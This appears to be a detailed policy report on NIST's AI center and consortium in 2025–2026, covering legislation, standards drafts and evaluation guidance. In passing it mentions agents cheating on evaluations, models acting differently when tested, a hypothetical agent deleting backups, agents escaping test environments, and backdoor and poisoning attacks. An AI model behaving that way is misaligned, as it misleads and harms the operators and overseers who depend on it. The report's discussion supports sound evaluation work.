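The more detailed one, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which is double the current budget and about a quarter of the British one. Authorization only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. The section would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

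Several of its provisions respond to the problems of 2025 and 2026:

- **Leadership.** The Commerce Secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment. Nothing would stop the Secretary from firing that director.
- **Staff.** The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. This would still be far below what AI companies offer, but it would make a government job easier for a researcher to accept.
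- **Access.** Organizations with a proven ability to *evaluate* advanced systems, and not only those that develop them, could sign voluntary testing agreements.
- **Definitions.** The center would have to publish the characteristics of the AI systems it covers, unlike the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409.
- **A voice in the White House.** The director would take part in interagency work on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would put some of the reporting that the AP described on a formal footing.

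The director would also have to try to consult academics, nonprofits and small businesses, but only "as the Director determines appropriate". That is weaker than an open comment round, in which officials can't choose who writes to them.

The other proposal, the discussion draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would keep the name CAISI and give the center a longer list of duties. The center would meet twice a year with agencies, companies and other stakeholders, support guidelines on interpretability, and analyze audits of the largest developers by licensed outside bodies. The draft would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

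Those duties would bring the center's work much closer to safety researchers' concerns than AISI's drafts were. The draft defines interpretability to include finding the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior", and it treats a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if enough people could be hurt. In exchange, it would preempt state laws, possibly including California's SB 53. Researchers who trust NIST might accept that trade, but others might prefer to keep the state law because the center has lost its directors and stopped publishing test results.

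Neither proposal had changed the center's position by early December, when it still had its $10 million budget and its acting director. The committee's text would also leave the publication problem largely unsolved. The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. Information that a company gives the center would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that company's related activities. It is unclear whether these protections would cover the center's own test scores for a model the company has lent it. If they did, the company could keep a bad score private.

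## The consortium after 2025: rewritten terms and the 2026 relaunch

NIST began changing the consortium three months before Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute. In early March 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, it sent members an updated CRADA, the research agreement each had signed. The consortium then did little in public until May 2026, when NIST relaunched it with a new name, six task groups and another amendment to sign.

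### The 2025 agreement

The details of the 2025 changes come from a report in Wired, of which EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* is a copy. NIST made three changes that matter here:

- It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.
- It removed the development of tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and for "labeling synthetic content".
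- It asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias", which it linked to human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

The earlier agreement had encouraged members to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality, according to the trade magazine B&T, which credits Wired. The new one asked them to look for ideological bias. Testers can measure some kinds of ideological bias, and CAISI later did so when it checked how far DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

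Some press accounts described more drastic changes. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, and B&T wrote that scientists should "avoid considering" them. Wired reported, more narrowly, that NIST had deleted the terms from a list of skills. That would not stop a member such as Redwood Research from working on AI safety or raising it in a meeting, but members could no longer point to the agreement's mention of AI safety when asking a working group to take it up.

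The cut to work on synthetic content probably had a more direct effect, because one of the consortium's five working groups was dedicated to that subject.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this against the contract itself. NIST offers its template only to "qualifying applicants".

### Fourteen quiet months

There is little public record of the consortium between March 2025 and May 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST use the consortium to develop a new measurement science for AI. NIST set up a web page for new applications that December. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed a "re-envisioned NIST AI Consortium" as upcoming.

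NIST later wrote that it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests they had mostly stopped. They hadn't stopped completely, since *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists the consortium as one of four sources of input for NIST's preliminary standards. The others are email, listening sessions hosted by outside organizations, and a working group on coordinating AI standards.

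NIST also got much of its outside help through other channels during this period. Its request for information on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions, more than the consortium had members. CAISI also signed separate agreements with individual organizations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, that gave it access to private benchmarks and let it share improved versions of them. All three were already consortium members, so membership alone evidently didn't cover what they and CAISI wanted to do together. A safety organization with a test that the government needs may get further with its own agreement than as one of 290 members.

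### A new purpose

NIST announced on May 29, 2026, that it was relaunching the AI Safety Institute Consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The announcement cites the National AI Initiative Act, the AI Action Plan, and Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in his first week back in office to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

NIST kept most of the sentence that describes the consortium's purpose but changed the stated aim of the members' measurement techniques. In the original version, which NIST's *Federal Register Notice* reproduces, members would develop techniques to encourage the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", especially for "the most advanced AI systems". In the new version, the techniques would "promote the development and use of AI" (NIST, 2026).

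FedScoop described this as continuing the trend away from safety. That fairly describes the wording, although NIST also promised that much of the consortium's earlier work would continue. For safety researchers, the missing reference to the most advanced systems may matter more than the missing word "safe". They are mainly concerned with a few very capable models, and the consortium's remit is now much broader.

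PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists 13 focus areas from the notice, including healthcare, agriculture, energy and law enforcement. A few are closer to safety researchers' interests, such as chemical and biological risks, monitoring after release, and high-security data centers, which could help developers prevent the theft of model weights. The list also includes authenticating digital content, which NIST had cut from the agreement in 2025.

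### Joining in 2026

Any organization with relevant expertise, products, data or models can apply, including those outside the United States. Applicants submit a letter of interest through an online form, which NIST estimates takes about five minutes. The form has no deadline. NIST plans to review applications roughly twice a year, and the first review was due to start within 60 days of the announcement. A safety group that misses one review will therefore probably wait about six months for the next, compared with two years after the 2024 deadline.

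NIST still selects members first come, first served, but it also screens every applicant under unpublished internal procedures. It doesn't admit individuals. PolicyRisk says joining is free, so NIST may have dropped the $1,000 annual fee that VentureBeat reported in 2024.

The list of expertise that NIST wants has also changed. In 2023 it included AI safety and red-teaming. By October 2026 it included neither, but it did include security vulnerabilities, governance, testing and evaluation methods, and interpretability. A group like Apollo Research could easily describe its work in those terms rather than as "safety" expertise.

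Every person who contributes must be named in the organization's agreement with NIST, even someone who only helps informally. A nonprofit that wants to bring a virologist to one meeting has to amend the agreement, and the virologist can't take part until NIST has returned the signed copy. Large companies can name many people at the start, but small organizations rely more on outside experts.

Existing members did not have to reapply. NIST wrote in the Federal Register that they "may be asked" to sign amendments to their agreements, but wrote in its press release that they "must sign" one. By late July, it had sent draft amendments to all original members whose agreements were still active. NIST doesn't seem to have explained what happens to a member that refuses, but the press release gives members no option to continue on the old terms.

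### What members may say

The amended agreement includes a short statement about the consortium that members may use in public. It lets them say they are working with NIST on measurements that promote the "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and adds that NIST does not endorse anyone's products. NIST tells members in its FAQ, "Any further public statements should not be made," and promises "appropriate action" against those who go further. Members may repost news about NIST's AI work only if it originally came from NIST. They should send NIST the draft of anything like an op-ed before publication so that its staff can "review and clear" it.

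There are ordinary reasons for such rules. NIST doesn't want a software company to advertise its membership as a government endorsement, and members may speak more freely in meetings if nobody can quote them afterwards. It is unclear how much of this is new, since the original agreement may have had similar limits.

But the rules restrict much more than false advertising. In 2024, SIIA said it was pleased to have helped develop the generative AI companion. That remark was harmless, but the approved statement includes nothing like it. A safety researcher who believed that a task group had suppressed an important finding would be even less free to say so.

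The limit applies to statements about the consortium, so members can presumably still criticize NIST's public drafts. NIST didn't specify which subjects its advice on op-eds covers, so an organization that publishes a lot about AI policy, such as GovAI, would want clarification in writing before it signed. MIRI and other non-members can criticize NIST without asking permission.

### The six task groups

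NIST replaced the five working groups of 2024 with six task groups.

| Task group | What it is supposed to produce | Relevance to severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | A preliminary standard on how to assess AI systems | Indirect, through general rules for sound testing |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | Some, if the risks include dangerous capabilities |
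| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritized account of gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation | High |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to address misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models | Some, mainly on attacks |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | Indirect, through what developers disclose |
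| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on measuring chemical and biological risks | High |

The annotation group supports ARIA, a NIST program for assessing the effects of AI systems. Annotation generally means labeling examples, such as marking which of a chatbot's answers would mislead a patient. Evaluators need consistent labels because two people who disagree about what counts as a harmful answer will give the same model different scores.

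BENGAL is a joint effort with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. This group lists misinformation among its subjects, although the White House wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI Risk Management Framework.

#### Openings for safety researchers

The evaluation methods group is probably the best place for a safety researcher who works on testing. Most of the other groups have a product to deliver, while this one is supposed to decide which problems in the field matter most, with input from many kinds of organizations. Safety researchers have a long list of such problems, such as testers failing to get a model's best performance or models behaving differently when they recognize a test. NIST's CAISI has already published research on a related problem, AI agents cheating on evaluations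 to get higher scores.

However, a list of open questions binds nobody and recommends nothing to developers. Its value depends on whether NIST or someone else then funds the research. A researcher who gets deception onto the list draws attention to the problem, but would achieve more by getting a practice for addressing it into guidance.

The chemical and biological group covers a risk that both safety researchers and the administration worry about. It is the only task group that NIST describes as a restart of earlier work, so members can build on what they presented at the December 2024 plenary. But NIST has promised only that the group will "share insights", and much of its work may stay private for good reasons. The consortium may also set up separate groups for national security research. NIST alone would decide who joins them, and planned to set their security requirements after the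 launch. A foreign organization such as GovAI might be excluded from the discussions where its comments would matter most.

#### What happened to the old working groups

Of the five old groups, the capability evaluations group has the clearest successors, the evaluation methods group and the chemical and biological group. Some of the work on managing generative AI risks continues under other names. At the 2024 plenary, members presented a template for reporting on risk management, and the documentation group is now working on its own templates.

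The groups on synthetic content, red-teaming, and safety and security have no direct successor. BENGAL will study attacks on language models, which overlaps with red-teaming, but for the needs of intelligence analysts. Synthetic content remains a focus area without a task group, and no task group is now responsible for working out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The loss of the safety and security group matters most for safety researchers, because that group included the task force that Schuett of GovAI belonged to, and its subject was close to that of NIST AI 800-1.

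### How a zero draft becomes a standard

Two of the task groups are connected to NIST's "zero drafts", the preliminary standards that NIST writes with outside help and then gives away. NIST announced the project in March 2025 because people had told it they wanted AI standards quickly and wanted a much wider range of contributors, two goals that are hard to reconcile.

The zero draft on AI testing shows how the process is meant to work:

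1. **Topic.** NIST proposed four topics and asked which to put first. It chose testing and documentation. It passed over synthetic content and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems, but may return to them.
2. **Outline.** NIST published a detailed plan for the testing standard and asked for input by September 12, 2025.
3. **Draft.** NIST turns the outline and the comments into a full text, then revises it after further rounds of comments.
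4. **Submission.** NIST sends the result to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
5. **International proposal.** INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and its sister organization, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).
6. **Standard.** If SC 42 accepts the project, its members redraft the text and vote on it under the usual rules.

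The testing draft had not moved past the second step by July 30, 2026, more than ten months after the comment deadline. NIST updated its project page that day and still offered only the outline. The documentation draft took 16 months from the project's launch to its first full text. International work on either standard had yet to begin, so it is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time.

#### What the testing outline covers

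NIST's *Outline* (2025) distinguishes four terms that people in AI often use interchangeably. It uses *evaluation* as the broad term for judging how well something meets a set of criteria, by any clearly documented method. *Testing* is one such method that follows a strict procedure others can repeat. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks whether it does what its users need.

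The difference between verification and validation matters for safety because a system can meet its specification and still fail at its purpose. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, specifies that its chatbot's filter must block at least 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous biology requests. A tester sends all 1,000 and the filter blocks 994, which verifies that it meets the specification. But the filter's purpose is to stop novices from getting dangerous help, and they may phrase their requests in ways the test set doesn't cover. To validate the filter, Larkfield would need other evidence, such as a study of what real people manage to extract from the chatbot.

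NIST planned the standard as a framework for choosing a testing method, with examples and a catalog of techniques in two appendices. It did not plan to recommend particular tests or specify how long a red team should spend attacking a model, because it thought the methods were changing too fast to standardize.

Even so, the outline includes several things safety researchers had asked for elsewhere. Its list of typical evaluation goals includes preventing deliberate misuse, though it does not mention a model that pursues aims of its own. The outline also calls for guidance on keeping assessors independent. Evaluators would have to report what they could not measure and how uncertain their results are, which is close to MIRI's request for more honesty about the limits of tests. NIST also warned that results go out of date and that a system may behave differently with real users than it did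 in testing.

Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, objected in its comments that evaluation is "not limited to TEVV". It wanted room for methods such as exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The outline already treats evaluation as broader than testing and allows for interviews and surveys, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. When NIST publishes the draft, readers can check whether it gives substantial guidance on those methods or only mentions them briefly.

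In August 2026, NIST released a separate draft on AI testing that is easy to confuse with this one, but it is ordinary NIST guidance, not a zero draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method, called "TEVV-Athlon", that organizations can use to build their own assessments.

#### The documentation draft

The full text of the other zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026. It provides templates for describing AI datasets and models to the public and was open for comment until September 16.

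Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters. Larkfield's document on Lark 3 would therefore leave out the filter that reads whole conversations, although that filter is the main reason the company thinks it can safely offer the model. Amironesei and Dunietz found no principled way to include some surrounding components without including entire systems, for which documentation practices are less mature. They invited reviewers to suggest a way. The consortium's documentation group also covers systems and tests, so a researcher who cares about safeguards could raise the problem there too.

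Commenters on this draft may also learn more easily whether they had any influence, because NIST may acknowledge "significant contributions" in the final text. It did not acknowledge individual comments on NIST AI 800-1. NIST welcomed exact replacement wording, and asked people who used AI to write their comments to disclose it and to include insights that an AI assistant could not easily have supplied.

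#### Where the final wording gets decided

A few NIST staff make the final decisions on ordinary guidance, but they give up that control at the fourth step of the zero-draft process. NIST does not expect to maintain the testing text after that, and will have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor". Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to contribute heavily to the international work on documentation, but as "just one voice among many".

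In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Nobody has to adopt a standard, but a company that claims to conform must meet every requirement. Suppose a safety researcher persuades NIST to write that assessors "shall" be independent of the developer. A year or two later, SC 42 could change this to "should", and no one on that committee would have to read the comments sent to NIST. A company could then use its own staff for every test and still claim to conform.

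So a researcher who comments on a zero draft also needs to follow the text into INCITS/AI or another country's standards body, or find an ally who will. That takes much more time than writing a letter, and companies with permanent standards staff are better prepared for it.

The early stage still matters because committees rarely rewrite a complete draft from scratch. The outline determines which subjects get their own clause, and someone has to argue later for any subject it leaves out. Researchers who fail to convince NIST also get another chance, possibly through a country whose officials are more sympathetic.

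The transfer has another advantage after the events of 2025 and 2026. A president can have a passage removed from NIST guidance or leave the guidance in draft indefinitely, but once SC 42 has accepted a text, the US government has to persuade other countries to change it. The finished standard might also carry more legal weight than a NIST draft. The Texas act, for example, lets a company base its defense on another "internationally recognized" risk management framework, though a court would have to decide whether a standard about testing qualifies.

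### Members and results since the relaunch

The consortium's size barely changed between the end of 2024 and the relaunch. NIST reported more than 290 members in both December 2024 and March 2026. The older figure of more than 280 in the relaunch notice described the group NIST had originally brought together.

Changes in membership are harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute joined at some point after the 2024 launch. NIST does not seem to have announced which applicants it admitted after the first review, or whether any members left rather than sign the amendment. It said it sent the amendment to members with "active" agreements, which suggests that some agreements had already lapsed.

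The task groups had no visible publications by early December 2026, four months after NIST expected work to resume. The documentation draft is the closest thing to a result, but NIST released it in July, before the expected restart. Two NIST employees wrote it, and the consortium was only one source of input. Four months is a short time for volunteers, however, and the original consortium took ten months to hold its first in-person meeting.

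Outsiders may hear little even when there are results. NIST shares the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their "goals and outcomes", only with members, who can say almost nothing about them in public. The documentation draft is an exception because NIST has to publish a zero draft before it can collect comments on it.

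## Commenting on evaluation guidance in 2026: benchmarks and uplift studies

People outside the consortium can still comment on NIST's drafts. In 2026 the center formerly called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) released two new drafts for comment, one on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and one on studies of how much AI adds to what people can do. Both are for people who do measurement, unlike AISI's 2024 misuse draft, which was for developers managing a risk.

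### What the benchmark draft recommends

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, identifies the main audience as technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, including independent testers. The draft's intended users therefore include safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

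CAISI thought the field needed this advice because, as NIST wrote in a post on measurement science, many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, hires an outside evaluator to test its model Lark 3.

In the first stage, the evaluator writes down what it wants to measure and how Larkfield will use the result. Here it wants to measure whether Lark 3 can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, so that Larkfield can decide whether the model needs biology filters. The evaluator then picks a benchmark and records whether it measures that skill directly or is only a proxy, as a multiple-choice biology exam would be. The evaluator also considers whether the questions might have appeared in Lark 3's training data.

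In the second stage, the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator chooses the prompts, the number of attempts per question and how long the model may reason, and tries to keep results comparable between models, stay close to real use, control costs and get good performance out of the model. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI treated internet access as an especially important choice because a model can use it to look up the answers. The evaluator also checks for bugs, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong.

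In the last stage, the evaluator analyzes and reports the results. If Lark 3 answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, it scores 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%. That is good evidence that it beats an expert average of 60%, but not enough to rank it confidently below a rival that scored 73%. CAISI also asked evaluators not to claim more than a test supports. This test would show that Lark 3 can find mistakes in written procedures, but not that a novice using Lark 3 would succeed in a laboratory.

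The advice about claims is probably the most valuable part for safety researchers, because developers often cite benchmark scores to argue that a model is safe to release. CAISI also acknowledged that benchmarks suit structured tasks with answers a computer can check, and work less well for subjective tasks or tasks that involve people.

CAISI does not seem to have finalized NIST AI 800-2. An international guide from July 2026 still links to the public draft, and NIST's news list for the center showed no final version in early December. The list is weak evidence, since it also omits the draft's announcement.

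### Reliability as well as accuracy

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, who had asked AISI in 2024 to focus on marginal risk, joined colleagues from the university's AI Lab to comment on the new draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure a system's reliability as well as its accuracy.

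Two AI agents with the same accuracy can behave differently. Suppose each attempts 100 tasks five times. Agent A always completes the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of completing each task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |

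A business would prefer Agent A, because it could find out which 30 tasks to leave to people. But a criminal who can retry easily and tell when an attempt has worked would prefer Agent B. The Princeton researchers focused mainly on failures that hurt an agent's users, so a safety researcher would want evaluators to report the table's last row too.

Their evidence comes from 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they tested in more than 500 benchmark runs. They used twelve measures of four qualities:

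- *consistency*, or whether an agent does the same thing each time;
- *robustness*, or how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults;
- *predictability*, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- *safety*, or how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for the first three qualities barely improved. Agents often handled server failures well but failed when someone rephrased a request. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong.

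The researchers called these findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. One of these, a simulated customer service test called τ-bench, had errors in its answer key, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. Almost all agents scored better on predictability once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. The results also don't cover models released since late 2025. The case for repeating tests does not depend on these results, because a single average can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B.

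The researchers asked CAISI to make reliability a design principle for every evaluation, with repeated runs and deliberately varied conditions. They also wanted evaluators to say whether a result justifies using a system with or without human supervision. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to replace the person checking its work.

CAISI could adopt much of this with modest edits, because the draft already lists the number of attempts as a setting and mentions measuring worst-case behavior. The main obstacle is that running each task five times costs about five times as much, which Google can afford more easily than a nonprofit can.

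Princeton's request about transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, may matter most for safety. The draft calls releasing them an emerging practice, and the researchers wanted CAISI to call transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating safety. They read τ-bench transcripts themselves and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, which the final scores would have hidden. Transcripts could also help outsiders notice an agent cheating. Repeated runs help less with an agent that recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them, because it would look perfectly consistent.

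### What other commenters wanted

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, including EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology, signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different houses.

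NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage. If nobody decides to look for discrimination, even a technically perfect evaluation will miss it. The same is true of deception or any other behavior an evaluator leaves out of the plan. NFHA's staff also checked the raw data by hand and found false answers and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

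The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing and employment: treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and producing worse outcomes for a protected group. They wanted evaluators in these areas to combine benchmarks with human review, red-teaming and field tests. They also wanted advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm, which the draft's three stages don't cover.

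Several of their requests are for NIST to "require" something, which it cannot do in voluntary guidance. NIST could recommend a test for discrimination, though the White House's objections to diversity language in NIST guidance might make that politically difficult.

The Box Commons, a lesser-known organization, came closer to safety researchers' usual concerns. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends treating "behavioral safety" as a separate area of evaluation. The comment also points out that insurers and regulators may rely on evaluation results, and that many readers of those results will not be technical experts.

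METR and Apollo Research do not seem to have published comments on the draft, though they may have sent some privately. CAISI took comments by email and did not plan to publish them, but it warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders could compare requests for changes to the 2024 misuse draft with its later version, but they will find that hard to do here unless commenters released their letters themselves. METR could also reach CAISI through its separate agreement on benchmarks.

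### A draft that other governments already use

Other governments began to build on NIST AI 800-2 while it was still a draft. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from ten members including the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators. The guide cites the NIST draft throughout and uses three of its design principles.

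The guide goes further on getting a model's best performance, which METR and IAPS had stressed in their 2024 comments. It advises evaluators to score every model the same way but allows them to use different prompts for different models. If Lark 3 does badly with a prompt that suits its rival, the low score may be due more to the prompt than to Lark 3's ability. The guide also tells evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgments on a sample of answers.

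For testing AI agents, it refers readers to other works, including the NIST draft, a METR protocol and the paper behind Princeton's comment. METR and the Princeton researchers therefore reached an international audience before CAISI finished its draft.

But the public comment period came late in this process. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, along with representatives of industry and technical organizations. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the meeting led to a preliminary consensus that reflects CAISI's draft. The network published the consensus on February 13, more than six weeks before comments closed. Researchers at the San Diego meeting could influence it before publication, but a comment sent to CAISI in March could at most change later versions.

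### Measuring uplift

CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Under its new name, CAISSI, it released NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, as an initial public draft on November 24, 2026. "SI" is the administration's term for AI. Comments on the draft are due by February 22, 2027.

The uplift draft's number, SP 2400-801, could be confused with that of NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guidance. NIST's report on attacks against machine learning used to be AI 100-2, and its new draft is SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. But the uplift and misuse drafts have different titles, and the number alone isn't enough to conclude that one replaces the other.

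*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, notes that most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, so any differences between the groups before one of them gets the model are due to chance. Developers and governments increasingly use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

Uplift studies can measure whether a model helps people complete a task, which benchmarks can't. Even if Lark 3 scores well on a benchmark, a novice might not know what to ask it, might not believe its answer, or might lack the practical skill to act on it.

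Larkfield's first trial had only 30 volunteers in each group, so suppose it runs a larger one with the same harmless laboratory task.

| Group | Volunteers | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 140 | 18 | 13% |
| Unprotected Lark 3 | 140 | 39 | 28% |

The uplift is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary by chance, is √(0.13 × 0.87/140 + 0.28 × 0.72/140), or about 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 6 to 24 points. This range is well above zero, so Larkfield can be fairly confident that Lark 3 helps novices.

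However, Larkfield's limit is that novices with the model must not succeed more than twice as often as those without it. In the trial, they succeeded 2.2 times as often, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.6. The trial therefore shows uplift, but not whether it exceeds the limit. With four times as many volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would still run from about 1.7 to 2.8. Larkfield would need around 5,600 people in each group to rule out a ratio of two.

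So Larkfield also needs a rule for inconclusive results. A cautious company might release a model only if the whole interval is below two, while a less cautious one might release it unless the whole interval is above two. Even if both ran identical, flawless trials, they would make opposite decisions when the interval included two.

#### What can go wrong in a trial

Paskov and colleagues point out that the methods for randomized trials are well established, but researchers have paid less attention to how they work with frontier AI. One difficulty is keeping AI away from the comparison group. If a fifth of Larkfield's internet-only volunteers secretly used a similar chatbot, and it helped them as much as Lark 3 helped the other group, the expected difference would shrink from 15 points to 12, making Lark 3 look safer than it is.

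Banning chatbots creates a different problem if ordinary people, including attackers, already use them. Larkfield would be measuring what Lark 3 adds to a world without AI. Allowing older chatbots would give a better estimate of what the new release adds, but it would bring back the rising baseline that was a problem for AISI's approach to marginal risk. A careful study could include both comparison groups, but it would have to recruit more people.

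The results also depend on which volunteers are chosen. People who rarely use AI may get little help from Lark 3 even though a practiced user would get a lot. A laboratory trial can take months, and by then the developer may have a more capable model.

In medicine, the CONSORT standard lists what researchers should report about a randomized trial, and SPIRIT lists what they should include in the plan they write beforehand. A commenter could ask CAISI to recommend similar lists for uplift studies. Publishing the plan in advance would make it harder for a developer to change the definition of success after seeing the results. For studies involving biological weapons, CAISI would also have to say which details a developer should keep private.

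AISI had already advised on uplift studies, including their sample sizes, in the second draft of its misuse guidance. If CAISI finishes the new document, some of that advice could become official.

### The security of AI agents

CAISI also asked in early 2026 for information on the security of AI agents. According to Smith, the threats it highlighted included *data poisoning*, where someone tampers with the material a model learns from, and *backdoor attacks*, where someone plants a hidden trigger that later makes the model misbehave.

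Both threats need an attacker. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argues that a technically secure agent "can still cause catastrophic harm" through its own behavior. This is a good objection. Suppose Larkfield tells an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent deletes the company's backups. No intruder was involved, and every password and access rule worked as intended.

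The next round of comments also focused on attackers. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that concentrates on AI agents, with comments due by December 18. It sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, and describes ways to limit the damage. NIST wants later standards to use the draft's definitions, so changing one could have a lasting effect. Because the taxonomy is organized around attacks, it has no obvious place for an agent that acts on its own initiative.

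NIST addressed that problem in the October incident practices it issued with NSA and CISA, which cover actions that neither an agent's operator nor an attacker told it to take. The practices also define near misses, which GovAI's researchers had unsuccessfully asked AISI to cover, and advise developers to set criteria for recognizing them. GovAI's comment may have had a delayed effect, but the additions may instead have been prompted by incidents, disclosed by several developers by October, in which agents escaped their test environments.

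Outsiders' best chance to influence the October practices may have been a workshop in May. More than 400 people from government, companies, universities and other groups discussed AI incidents there, including unintended actions as well as cyberattacks and misuse, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In its report on the workshop, NIST listed new resources for developers as possible future work.

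### From managing risk to measuring it

The first four documents in NIST's AI 800 series show how the center's priorities changed. The first is guidance for developers on managing misuse risk, and the second is the benchmark draft. The third, from February 2026, is about statistics and uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can often estimate uncertainty more precisely. The fourth collects findings on monitoring AI systems after release. Most of the center's new work is about measurement, though it still publishes guidance on managing risk, such as the October incident practices.

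*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from another part of NIST, introduced draft NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment from August 7 to October 6. Under this framework, a hospital could, for example, combine a benchmark with a trial among its own doctors. This flexibility helps an organization study its own use of AI, but it makes results harder to compare between organizations. NIST AI 800-2 covers a narrower subject in more detail, so it is more useful for comparing the dangerous capabilities of different models.

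Safety researchers gain a good deal from this work. Better tests would ease some of MIRI's doubts about evaluations and make it harder for a developer to dismiss a worrying result as an artifact or present a weak test as proof of safety. Researchers can also work on measurement with officials who dislike the word "safety", because an administration that wants to know whether a Chinese model is good at hacking needs many of the same methods as a researcher worried about an American one.

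Measurement guidance could also gain force through other institutions. California requires large developers to describe capability thresholds, which would be easier to compare if developers measured capabilities the same way. CAISI has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Purchasing officers can more easily ask a supplier for a confidence interval than for proof that it manages risk well.

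The benchmark draft doesn't address how much danger is acceptable or who decides. Its last stage ends with a report, while AISI's misuse guidance also covered safeguards and the decision to release a model. A developer could follow every practice in NIST AI 800-2, find that its model is highly dangerous, report this accurately and still release it. GovAI's safety cases and MIRI's red lines have no natural place in a document about benchmarks.

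The question of limits should not wait for better measurement. Some would argue that measurement has to come first, because a limit is useless if nobody can tell when a model is over it. That is a fair reason to work on tests now, but Larkfield's trial would leave room for doubt even with hundreds of volunteers in each group, and without guidance Larkfield would decide alone how to handle that doubt.

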